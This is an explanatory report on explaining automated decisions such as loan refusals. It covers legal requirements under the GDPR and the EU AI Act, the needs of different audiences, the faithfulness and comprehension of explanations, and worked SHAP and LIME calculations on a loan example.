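# Explaining automated decisions: methods, user understanding and legal compliance

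## Automated decisions and the people who need them explained

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or largely determines. Banks use such models to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to decide who receives a benefit and how much. People can lose a home or an income as a result, so several laws oblige the organisation to explain the decision. The research field of explainable AI develops explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an account of why a model gave a particular output. The affected person, whom the decision is about, usually has the most at stake, but staff, supervisors and courts also need explanations, for different purposes.

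Automated decisions work in much the same way everywhere. An organisation collects data about a person, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The score is usually a prediction based on patterns in past cases. People in the organisation choose the threshold, and moving it changes outcomes without changing the model. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an insurer whose system extracts words and sentiment from drivers' social media posts. The system classes each driver as safe or unsafe and converts the class into a risk score, which the insurer uses to set the premium.

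An automated decision does not have to involve AI, but it does have to involve some evaluation of the person. When a shop's terminal rejects a type of card that the shop does not take, it only applies a decision a human made in advance, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a companion page on the UK's General Data Protection Regulation. That law's special safeguards apply only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. By the ICO's criteria, meaningful involvement requires more than occasional spot checks, and a human reviewer should consider the case before the decision takes effect, have the authority to change it, and understand the system's logic and limits.

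For most purposes the wider definition is more useful, because when a clerk follows the score almost every time, the score in effect determines the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo reports that the court held that a bureau's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

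Credit is the standard example, but the stakes are just as clear when automated decisions affect people's work. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced one of the larger penalties in this area. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority identified incidents between 2018 and 2022 in which Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer reviews. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. Uber has appealed.

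### A refused loan

Suppose a lender approves an application when its model puts the chance of repayment at 0.80 or higher. An applicant spends 45% of income on debt and has one missed payment on file. For comparison, take a reference applicant who spends 20% of income on debt and has no missed payments. The model gives these predictions for the two of them and for the two cases in between:

| Income spent on debt | Missed payments | Predicted chance of repayment | Lender's decision |
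|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.88 | Approve |
| 45% | None | 0.84 | Approve |
| 20% | One | 0.80 | Approve |
| 45% | One | 0.66 | Refuse |

Neither fact would get the application rejected by itself. The high debt alone lowers the prediction by 0.04, and the missed payment alone lowers it by 0.08. If the two effects simply added up, the prediction would be 0.76, but the model gives 0.66. The further drop of 0.10 appears only when both facts are present, which statisticians call an interaction. The debt therefore has no single effect. It lowers the prediction by 0.04 for an applicant without a missed payment and by 0.14 for an applicant with one.

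### Why people cannot read many models directly

A table with four rows can completely describe a model with two inputs that each take two values, but with thirty such inputs the table would need more than a billion rows. Some models are simple enough to understand without such a table. In a linear regression, each input has one coefficient, which applies whatever the other inputs are, so a reader can consider the inputs one at a time. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, contrast this with deep neural networks, which pass the inputs through several hidden layers with thousands of parameters or more. The parameters interact in non-linear ways, which makes it impossible to attribute an output conclusively to particular combinations of inputs.

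Publishing a model's code would not be enough to explain its decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the estimate that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once, so a human supervisor may not understand a lender's model even when it is fully documented. Secrecy makes the problem worse. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms only partially understood the AI technologies they used because they had bought models from third parties.

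A lender that must explain its decisions can use a readable model, one simple enough for its own rules or points to serve as the explanation. In a decision tree, for example, a person follows a series of if-then questions to an answer. Or the lender can keep a complex model that people cannot read directly and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes afterward. Researchers have not settled on terms for this contrast. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for its output, and they note that the US standards body NIST uses the two words in nearly the opposite way.

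Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation, such as "high debt together with a missed payment took this applicant below 0.80", accounts for one case. A global explanation, such as "a missed payment lowers the prediction more than high debt does", describes the whole model. This global explanation is true of every row in the table, but it leaves out the combination that led to this refusal.

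Whether a model is readable or needs post-hoc methods is a separate question from whether an explanation is global or local. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, pairs readable models with global explanations and post-hoc methods with local ones. This is a reasonable description of common practice, but other combinations are possible. Tracing a single applicant's path through a decision tree gives a local explanation of a readable model. Wilson also lists a global post-hoc method, which shuffles the values of one input across all cases and measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

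### Who wants an explanation, and for what

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without specifying who has to interpret it. They grouped the people connected to a model by role and worked through several scenarios, including a loan application.

The affected person in that scenario wants to know why the lender refused, and usually wants to do something about it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) expresses such needs as questions, including "why not?" (why the outcome differs from the one they hoped for) and "how to be that?" (what would produce the other outcome). The right answer depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the credit file is accurate. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, the applicant needs to learn that the lender counted it, because without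 it the prediction would be 0.84 and the refusal would no longer stand. This information helps with contestation, which means challenging a decision as wrong so that someone will review and reverse it. If the record is accurate, the applicant would benefit more from knowing that cutting debt payments to 20% of income would bring the prediction to 0.80. Steps like this, which lead to a better decision in future, are called recourse.

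People affected by automated decisions need information about more than the model. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) argues that people often cannot contest a decision without information about their legal rights, and that their lawyers need different information. *Information That Matters* (2024), an empirical study of people without AI expertise whom algorithmic decisions could affect, also highlights information about intention, which a list of the model's inputs would not supply.

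At least two kinds of staff need explanations, and their needs differ. Tomsett and colleagues observe that at many lenders the employee who talks to the applicant only passes on a result, while more senior people have set the logic behind it. This employee needs something accurate to tell the applicant. A reviewer who can overrule the model needs help spotting its errors, and *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* adds that such reviewers should understand their own legal liability. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes the person who approves every output before anyone acts on it from the person who monitors the system and can stop it. The person monitoring the system needs a wider view than an explanation of one case can give.

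A model validator checks the model independently of the team that built it, both before the lender uses it and while it is in use. Validators mostly need global explanations. A validator of the loan model would want to know whether the extra drop of 0.10 reflects how indebted borrowers with missed payments behave or is an accident of the training data, and whether it would hold in a recession. The financial supervisor, the public authority that oversees the lender, has similar technical questions but asks them to hold the firm to account. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list what supervisors worry about when nobody can explain a model: underpriced risk that builds up unnoticed, unreliable calculations of the capital a bank must hold, and unlawful discrimination. An explanation of one applicant's decision would rarely reveal any of these problems.

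A court or an ombudsman looks back at one disputed decision, perhaps years later. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the system must therefore either have stored its explanation at the time or be able to regenerate an identical one. They add that investigators may want to rerun the old model with altered inputs, which takes a lot of work when the lender keeps updating the model. A court also needs a justification, meaning reasons why the decision was right under the applicable rules, however the model works internally. Even if the four predictions described the loan model perfectly, the refusal could still be unlawful, for instance if the rules barred the lender from counting a missed payment that old.

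These interests conflict. An applicant benefits from a detailed account of the model, while the lender may fear that applicants will use the details to game it or that competitors will copy it. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) treat satisfying such differing needs as the purpose of explanation. They build a layered model around this purpose that links methods to outcomes step by step.

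### Faithful explanations and understood ones

An explanation can fail in two unrelated ways, whoever receives it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) states that an explanation should make sense to a human user and accurately reflect the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what drove the model's output. Comprehension is what a person can correctly say, predict or judge after seeing the explanation, which is different from feeling informed. For example, a printout of every parameter in a neural network is entirely faithful, but a loan applicant would learn nothing from it.

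The opposite failure, a clear explanation that misleads people about the model, is harder to notice. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused your application because of a missed payment." The applicant may well find this clear and convincing, and conclude that one missed payment means refusal. But the model approves a person with that missed payment and ordinary debt, at exactly 0.80, so the conclusion is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is, and insist that it must be distinguished from faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

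Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system to show that explanations can improve users' decisions without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its output. The system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a model's readability as a claim to be checked. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for its use.

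### Four positions

There are four competing positions on what the refused applicant, and everyone else with an interest in the decision, should receive. Supporters of feature scores keep the complex model and give each input, here the debt and the missed payment, a number for how much it pushed this prediction up or down. Advocates of readable models say the lender should not have used a model that needs such scores to be understood. Proponents of counterfactual explanations leave out the model's inner workings and state a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision. For example, the lender would have approved the application if 20% of the applicant's income went to debt. The fourth group wants the applicant to have reasons and evidence for contesting the refusal, including where the record of the missed payment came from and which rule allows the lender to count it.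 The technical disagreements are about whether a post-hoc explanation can be faithful enough to rely on and whether using a readable model reduces accuracy. The groups also disagree about whether an affected person gains more from knowing how to get approved next time or from having grounds to reverse the decision now, and about whether a duty to explain concerns the model's workings or the justification for what the lender did.

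## How an explanation is supposed to lead to understanding and compliance

Supporters of the four positions disagree about what a refused applicant should receive, but they all expect it to achieve something, such as a corrected credit file or a lender that follows the law. Layered models set out the steps by which this should happen. Langer and colleagues developed an especially detailed one, which is easiest to follow backwards from the final goal. Applicants want fair decisions and supervisors want lawful ones, and they ask for explanations because they cannot tell whether the decisions are fair or lawful. An explanation does not change the system that makes the decisions, so it can help only by improving someone's understanding. The explanation method has to supply the information needed for that understanding.

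Tracing the steps from explanation to compliance helps to locate failures. Suppose a lender starts explaining its refusals, and a year later applicants with wrong entries on their files are no more likely to get them corrected. The method may have given a false account of the model. The account may have been true but unreadable. Or the applicants may have understood it and complained, only for the lender to ignore them. A better explanation algorithm would solve the problem only if the account was false. A computer scientist who checks only the output, or a lawyer who checks only that a notice went out, could easily miss the cause.

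### From a method to a satisfied need

Langer and colleagues list 29 needs that explanations might serve, drawn from more than 100 publications. They assign these needs to five groups: users (such as loan officers), developers, affected persons, deployers (who decide to bring a system into use) and regulators. Affected persons chiefly want fair and ethical treatment. Loan officers need to trust the model to the right degree, because they waste time second-guessing it if they trust it too little and miss its errors if they trust it too much. Deployers want their staff to accept the system and must make sure it complies with the law. Regulators want to know who is to blame for a mistake, which can be hard to settle when an officer acted on a wrong output and could not have known it was wrong.

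The model distinguishes two senses in which a need can be satisfied. The need for fairness is "substantially" satisfied if the system really is fair, and "epistemically" satisfied if the person concerned can tell whether it is. Explanations can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction, but they only sometimes affect substantial satisfaction. A loan officer who understands a recommendation can decide more independently whether to follow it, so the explanation directly improves substantial satisfaction. But if a supervisor learns from an explanation that a system discriminates, the system remains discriminatory until somebody rebuilds it. Similarly, if the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, an explanation can show the refused applicant that the record counted, but the refusal stands until the lender corrects the record and runs the system again.

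An explanation method produces "explanatory information", which may describe causes, contrast what happened with what did not, or state a counterfactual, in a text or a chart. Which kind is useful depends on the question. Langer and colleagues cite experiments by Vasilyeva and others in which people asked to name something's function preferred information about its purpose, while people asked to name its cause preferred information about its mechanism. Langer and colleagues doubt that existing methods produce much that a layperson can use. Post-hoc methods tend to give the same sort of information in the same format every time, and readable models are often readable only to people with some expertise. Choosing a readable model may therefore help a lender's analysts more than a loan applicant.

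One remedy is a human go-between, such as a developer who explains the system to a regulator. The whole process then happens twice, because the go-between has to understand the system before explaining it to anyone else. Another is an interactive explanation, which lets people ask for more detail or a different format, though Langer and colleagues found few fully interactive methods in 2021.

In this model, a person's understanding of a system is their mental model of it, the inner picture that lets them predict what the system will do. Researchers can test this with tasks. For example, after explaining the refusal to an applicant, they could describe a second applicant, who has one missed payment but spends only 20% of income on debt, and ask what the lender would decide. The right answer is approval, so an applicant who expects a refusal has misunderstood the system. People can also understand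 the same information differently. Technical detail that helps an experienced developer may confuse a novice, and anyone takes in less under time pressure or a heavy workload.

Better understanding does not always satisfy the need. People who know little about a system may trust it because they have not learned where it fails, and learning more may lead them to judge it better but trust it less. In an experiment by Langer and other colleagues, additional information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent to participants but also made them less willing to accept it. That result could please a regulator who wanted transparency, but not an employer who wanted acceptance.

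Context affects both how much people understand and how much their understanding helps them. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which explanations affected people's sense of a process's fairness only when the outcome violated their expectations. They also expect people to need more understanding when more is at stake. But they define context so broadly that, as they acknowledge, nobody can anticipate all of it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) uses a more practical set of four factors: who receives the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the regulations require, and whether the organisation needs explanations to operate, for example to obtain a safety certificate.

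Little of this had empirical support in 2021. Langer and colleagues sorted the publications by whether they had tested their claims. Trust was the need with the most empirical work. Eleven publications reported results on it, of which two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. None of the 35 publications that presented legal compliance as a benefit of explanations had investigated that claim empirically.

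Compliance also fits the chain poorly. Langer and colleagues treat it as a need of deployers, who can use explanations to check that a system is safe and does not discriminate. This works only if someone at the lender understands the explanation. But they also note that the GDPR arguably requires explanations in their own right. A lender might fulfil such a duty by sending the applicant an adequate notice, even if the notice improved nobody's understanding. That would be an exception to the claim that understanding is crucial for satisfying needs in general.

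### The chain inside financial firms

Langer and colleagues built their model from the literature. For *A Conceptual Model for Implementing Explainable AI by Design*, Van den Berg, Kuiper and colleagues (2023) asked people in two Dutch financial firms what they had to decide about explanations. One firm lends to small and medium-sized businesses and uses AI to accept and review customers. The other is a bank with more than three million customers, and the study covered its handling of arrears and a personal finance feature in its app. The researchers identified 46 types of decision from 15 interviews and grouped them into 17 categories. They added an eighteenth category, on training data, after the first of two focus groups.

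The Dutch model adds the decisions made before anyone chooses an explanation method. Two of its categories cover policy for the whole organisation, and the other sixteen cover a single use of AI, including the type of model and the data. In Langer's chain, the loan model already exists and somebody looks for a way to explain it, whereas in the Dutch firms the need to explain could change which model they built. A data engineer at the bank would accept a black-box model only if it performed substantially better, and even then would try to use insights from it to build a simpler one. A risk manager at the lender preferred the better-performing model, as long as he could understand what went into it and the results made sense.

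Several interviews also suggest that the chain from explanation to understanding and compliance can start with the wrong kind of information. According to the lender's chief technology officer, customers do not ask which features a model used or care whether a person or a model decided. They "just want to see a substantiation for that decision", which is closer to a justification than an account of the model. A marketing specialist at the bank said that staff do not open a conversation with information from the AI system, because the system might be wrong. In all four uses of AI, a member of staff passed the explanation on to the customer, so the chain ran once for the staff member and again for the customer.

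One of the eighteen categories, on how to evaluate explanations, came from earlier literature, and nobody mentioned it in the interviews. Both firms said they would address it in the near future. They were already using SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs, apparently without measuring whether the results made sense to the people who received them. The focus groups, which included regulators, consultants and people from financial firms, found the model fairly complete. That is some evidence that it covers the relevant decisions, but it doesn't show whether making those decisions carefully leads to better understanding.

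Wilson's CFA Institute report instead lists seven groups in finance and matches each group's responsibilities to what it needs from an explanation. Risk managers, for example, need to see how predictions change under stress, and internal auditors need to compare the model's decisions with human judgement. The scheme is more specific than Langer's five classes, but it omits the loan officer who has to talk to the applicant. Loan applicants need simple explanations that they can act on, and confidence that the system does not discriminate. Wilson separately warns that many people trust explanations without examining them, so an applicant could easily have that confidence without being able to tell whether the system discriminates.

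Wilson assumes that a firm can find a method to suit each need, but the report itself gives reasons to doubt this. According to the report, the field has no universally accepted benchmark for the quality of an explanation, different methods can explain the same decision differently, and a provider may choose whichever method best hides a bias or wins a regulator's approval. When explanations conflict, a firm that tailors them to each audience may therefore choose the ones that serve its own interests.

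In *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur place explanation within four layers of a financial institution. The innermost layer is the AI model, the focus of most research on explanation. Around it are the tools that staff see, then the firm's business and IT architecture, where speed and cost become pressing, and finally laws, markets and the people affected. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025 and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. They used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyse them statistically.

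One interview participant had shown SHAP charts to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, and the team could not understand them. The participant had to build a "translation layer" by hand, which sorted the effects into categories such as linear, inverse and complex. Another participant used a large language model to put the scores into more understandable words, and a third insisted on constantly checking such translations by hand for accuracy. Evite and colleagues warn that a language model's account may sound plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. A firm that translates an explanation to make it easier to understand therefore has to check the translation for faithfulness as well as the original.

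These professionals mostly described compliance as a precondition, whereas the chain treats it as a result. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval. Once a system had approval, whether staff would use it depended on how easy it was to understand. The pressure to explain also depended on the supervisor, and one participant described a market with a weak regime where nobody really asked how the model worked. The sample is small, mostly European, and was recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so the interviews are better evidence of how some professionals reason than of how common each view is.

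Researchers disagree on the order of the steps. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) summarises a hierarchy by Suresh and colleagues in which people perform tasks, such as finding out how an input influences the output, to meet objectives such as compliance, which in turn serve goals such as understanding. In Langer's model, understanding comes first and makes compliance possible, among other things.

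### Scoring methods against the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets specific legal requirements at the end of the chain from explanation to compliance. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses Langer's five classes to connect people's needs with those requirements, and argues that only explanations designed for human comprehension can link the two. However, *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) objects that the Act sets no precise thresholds for explainability or transparency, so developers have to guess whether their models will meet the standard.

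Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, try to make the guess more systematic. They connect methods to legal duties through properties: the law requires an explanation to have certain properties, and each method has them to a greater or lesser degree. They selected ten post-hoc methods that recent surveys often cite and rated each on seven properties, from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited). SHAP is one of the ten, and so is LIME, which approximates a complex model near a single case with a simple one. The properties fall into three groups:

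- Faithfulness covers whether the explanation names only inputs that influenced the output, whether it leaves out any that did, and whether it gives the model's full rationale.
- Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether the explanation is hard to manipulate.
- Complexity covers how few elements the explanation has and how detailed it is.

The team's legal expert judged which properties each provision of the AI Act demands. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation, Articles 13 and 14 concern instructions and human oversight, and Article 11 concerns technical documentation. A mandatory property gets a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. These weights are interpretations, since the Act contains no list of mandatory properties of this kind.

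A method's score for a provision comes from two formulas. Within each group of properties, the score is a weighted average:

*group score* = Σ (*weight* × *rating* ÷ 5) ÷ Σ *weight*

The compliance score is then the plain average of the groups that the provision requires:

*compliance score* = *fit* × (sum of group scores) ÷ (number of required groups)

The fit is 1 if the method explains the right kind of thing at the right time, and 0 otherwise. Article 11 requires a global account of the system before anyone uses it. LIME explains single decisions after the model has made them, so the framework excludes it from Article 11. Article 86 requires an explanation of one decision afterward, which both SHAP and LIME can give. The ratings and weights for Article 86 are as follows:

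| Property | Group | Weight | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that mattered | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves out no input that mattered | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Similar cases get similar explanations | Robustness | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | Robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Has few elements | Complexity | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For SHAP, the two ratings of 5 give a faithfulness score of 1.0. Robustness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, and complexity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The compliance score is the average of the three, 0.80. Sovrano and colleagues publish the same figure, which is the highest for this article. For LIME, faithfulness is 0.4, robustness is 0.2 and complexity is 0.6, so the compliance score is 0.40.

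These scores do not mean 80% and 40% compliance, although Sovrano and colleagues describe the score as a percentage of regulatory alignment. The calculation divides each rating by 5, and the lowest rating is 1, so a method that exhibits none of the properties would still score 0.20. If the lowest rating counted as zero, SHAP would still rank above LIME, but SHAP's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.75 and LIME's from 0.40 to 0.25.

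Averaging also lets a strength in one property offset a failure in another, even when both are mandatory. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, ranks second for Article 86 with a score of 0.68. It has the lowest possible rating for giving similar explanations in similar cases, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory, but its rules are very short and earn full marks for complexity. A court that considered consistency mandatory would probably not excuse its absence because the explanation was short.

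The ratings are the least firmly grounded part of the framework. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. They say the results are meaningful only for comparing the methods in the set. They also found that the rankings hold when the legal weights shift by up to 0.2, but that test kept the ratings fixed, and the ratings matter more. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its compliance score would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would rank first. Lower ratings are plausible because the 5s are for exact SHAP values, and Sovrano and colleagues note that approximate versions can be less faithful.

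The calculation does not measure whether anybody understands the explanation. Its closest measure is the rating for having few elements, on which SHAP and LIME are equal. Sovrano and colleagues left presentation out deliberately. They argue that the law usually regulates an explanation's content and requires only a reasonable level of clarity, and that a legal explanation can address an average customer instead of a particular one. Courts may well agree, but the method with the top score is the one whose charts the business team in Evite's interviews could not understand. The calculation also leaves out justification, so SHAP would score 0.80 even if the rules barred the lender from counting the missed payment.

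Sovrano and colleagues offer the scores as a guide to promising methods and say they "should not be interpreted as proof of legal compliance". They propose testing in real deployments whether the scores correspond to what the law requires.

### Predictions that evidence can check

The layered models are causal, so evidence can count against them. If a method gives sound information about a decision model, changing an input it identifies as important should change the output as the explanation implies. Two methods that describe the decision model correctly should not give an applicant contradictory reasons.

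People who receive that information should then predict the model's decisions and notice its mistakes better than people who do not. The benefit should vary with their expertise and the time they have. If people report feeling better informed but do no better at either task, this prediction has failed.

Langer's most distinctive claim is that explanations work through understanding. If so, better-judged trust and more successful contestation should appear where comprehension has improved and nowhere else. An experiment in which explanations raised trust but not comprehension would suggest that they persuaded people in some other way. Decisions could also improve without any faithful information, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system with the highlighted punctuation.

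The distinction between the two kinds of satisfaction suggests that explanations should help people detect wrong decisions, but that the number reversed should depend on whether someone has the authority and willingness to act. Researchers could test this prediction by counting errors found and errors corrected separately.

The scores for the AI Act imply that courts and supervisors should find SHAP explanations more acceptable than LIME ones under Article 86. The Dutch lender's remark about its customers suggests instead that authorities may mainly want to know what reasons a lender had and whether the law allowed them. The choice between SHAP and LIME would then make little difference to the result.

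## Explaining a complex model with feature scores

Supporters of feature scores would let a lender use whichever model predicts repayment best and explain its decisions afterwards. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability, which has grown because large datasets increase the benefits of complex models. Bowden, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management*, call the trade-off inevitable. If a method could explain any model, the lender would not have to choose between an accurate model and one it can explain.

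Feature scores are easy to compute for a linear model. Each score is the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and a reference value. The loan model is harder to score because an extra drop of 0.10 appears only when high debt and a missed payment occur together. To give debt a single score, somebody has to decide how to divide that drop between the two inputs.

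### Dividing the fall between debt and the missed payment

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who cooperate in a game should divide what they gain together. His method can be applied to the loan example by treating the inputs as the players and dividing among them the fall in the prediction from 0.88 for the reference applicant to 0.66 for the refused one. The calculation starts with the reference applicant, switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each switch. It then repeats this for every other possible order. Each input's share is the average change from switching it, taken over all the orders.

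| Order of switching | Change due to debt | Change due to missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.84 − 0.88 = −0.04 | 0.66 − 0.84 = −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Missed payment first | 0.66 − 0.80 = −0.14 | 0.80 − 0.88 = −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.22 |

For any number of inputs, let *F* be the set of all inputs and *v*(*S*) the prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

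*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, which gives the simple averages in the table.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo derived the same averages from first principles in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They prefer to split the log odds (the logarithm of the chance of one outcome divided by the chance of the other) because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. Using log odds makes little difference here, because the missed payment accounts for 60% of the gap in log odds and 59% of the gap in probability.

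Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores add up to the prediction. Here, 0.88 − 0.09 − 0.13 = 0.66.
- **Missingness:** an absent input gets a score of zero. In a comparison with a reference applicant, this means that an input on which the two applicants do not differ scores zero.
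- **Consistency:** if the lender changes the model so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not go down.

Consistency is easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable AI for Trees* that, with an older shortcut for scoring inputs to decision trees, an input's score could fall when they made that input clearly more important to the model.

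The three properties do not guarantee that a score describes anything that could happen to the applicant. No row of the loan table shows debt lowering the prediction by 0.09. That figure is the 0.04 drop from debt alone plus half of the extra 0.10 drop when debt and a missed payment occur together. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues therefore also offer interaction scores, which would be −0.04 for debt, −0.08 for the missed payment and −0.10 for the combination. These describe the loan model completely, but a model with thirty inputs has 435 pairs to report.

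### From two inputs to hundreds

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, usually starts from the model's average prediction instead of one reference applicant. It then measures how the expected prediction changes as each of the applicant's values becomes known, averaged over every order in which the values could be revealed. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP must fill them in, typically with values from other people's records. A common simplification treats the inputs as independent, which can create impossible applicants, such as one whose balance does not match their credit limit and utilisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof does not specify how to treat missing inputs, and that this choice affects the scores.

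With many inputs, the combinations of known and unknown values are too numerous to run. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, samples some of them, gets a prediction for each and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. A combination with *k* of the *M* inputs known gets this weight:

*weight* = (*M* − 1) ÷ [ C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs from *M*. With thirty inputs, a combination with one known input has a weight of 1/30, and a combination with fifteen has a weight of less than a billionth. The combinations with the largest individual weights therefore have almost all or almost none of the inputs known. Because the method works from a sample, its scores can vary from one run to the next.

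Tree models avoid this problem. Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) attributes the fast computation to this additive structure, since the general problem is intractable for some other kinds of model. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so an algorithm can handle one tree at a time. Within a tree, each end point depends only on the few inputs along the path to it, so the algorithm can follow those paths without listing every combination of inputs. The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the end points per tree times the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 16 end points each and a depth of 4, that is about 256,000 steps.

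Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that methods that work on any model would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease data, and more than three years to compute the interaction scores. Computation has since become much faster. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) scored three million rows with 127 inputs in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. Such scores are exact, meaning they contain no sampling error, but they still depend on how the algorithm fills in absent inputs, and the common tree algorithms offer two ways to do this.

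### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did not try to divide a prediction exactly. Their method, LIME, describes how the model behaves near one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case and get the model's prediction for each.
2. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
3. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted predictions, using only as many inputs as a person can take in.
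4. Read off the coefficients as feature scores.

In the loan example, an alteration can mean replacing the applicant's value with the reference value, so only four versions exist. Suppose the weight halves with each alteration. The best linear fit is then:

| Version of the applicant | Model's prediction | Weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% debt, one missed payment (the original) | 0.66 | 1 | 0.67 |
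| 20% debt, one missed payment | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 45% debt, no missed payment | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 20% debt, no missed payment | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The coefficients are about −0.11 for debt and −0.15 for the missed payment. Before rounding, they add up to −0.25, which overstates the real fall of 0.22 because a linear model cannot match all four predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights violate local accuracy, consistency or both. With Lundberg and Lee's weights, the regression gives coefficients of −0.09 and −0.13.

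The result also depends on how quickly the weights fall. If nearly all the weight is on the closest copies, the debt coefficient approaches −0.14, which is the debt's effect for someone who has already missed a payment. This applicant might find that figure more useful than the Shapley value, since it shows what would happen if only the debt changed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful where the complex model bends sharply near the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it with the explanation.

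### Turning scores into reasons

To turn scores into reasons for a customer, a firm can rank the inputs that counted against the applicant and name the top few. For the refused loan applicant, these would be the missed payment and then the debt. Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with a neural network that uses ten inputs. Their lender refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 25%. The reference applicant is at the 75th percentile on every input and has a 1.6% chance of default. One refused applicant has a 29.4% chance, and the scores divide the difference in log odds as follows:

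| Group of inputs | Score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 59.4% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 1.173 | 36.2% |
| Balances | 0.126 | 3.9% |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 | 0.5% |
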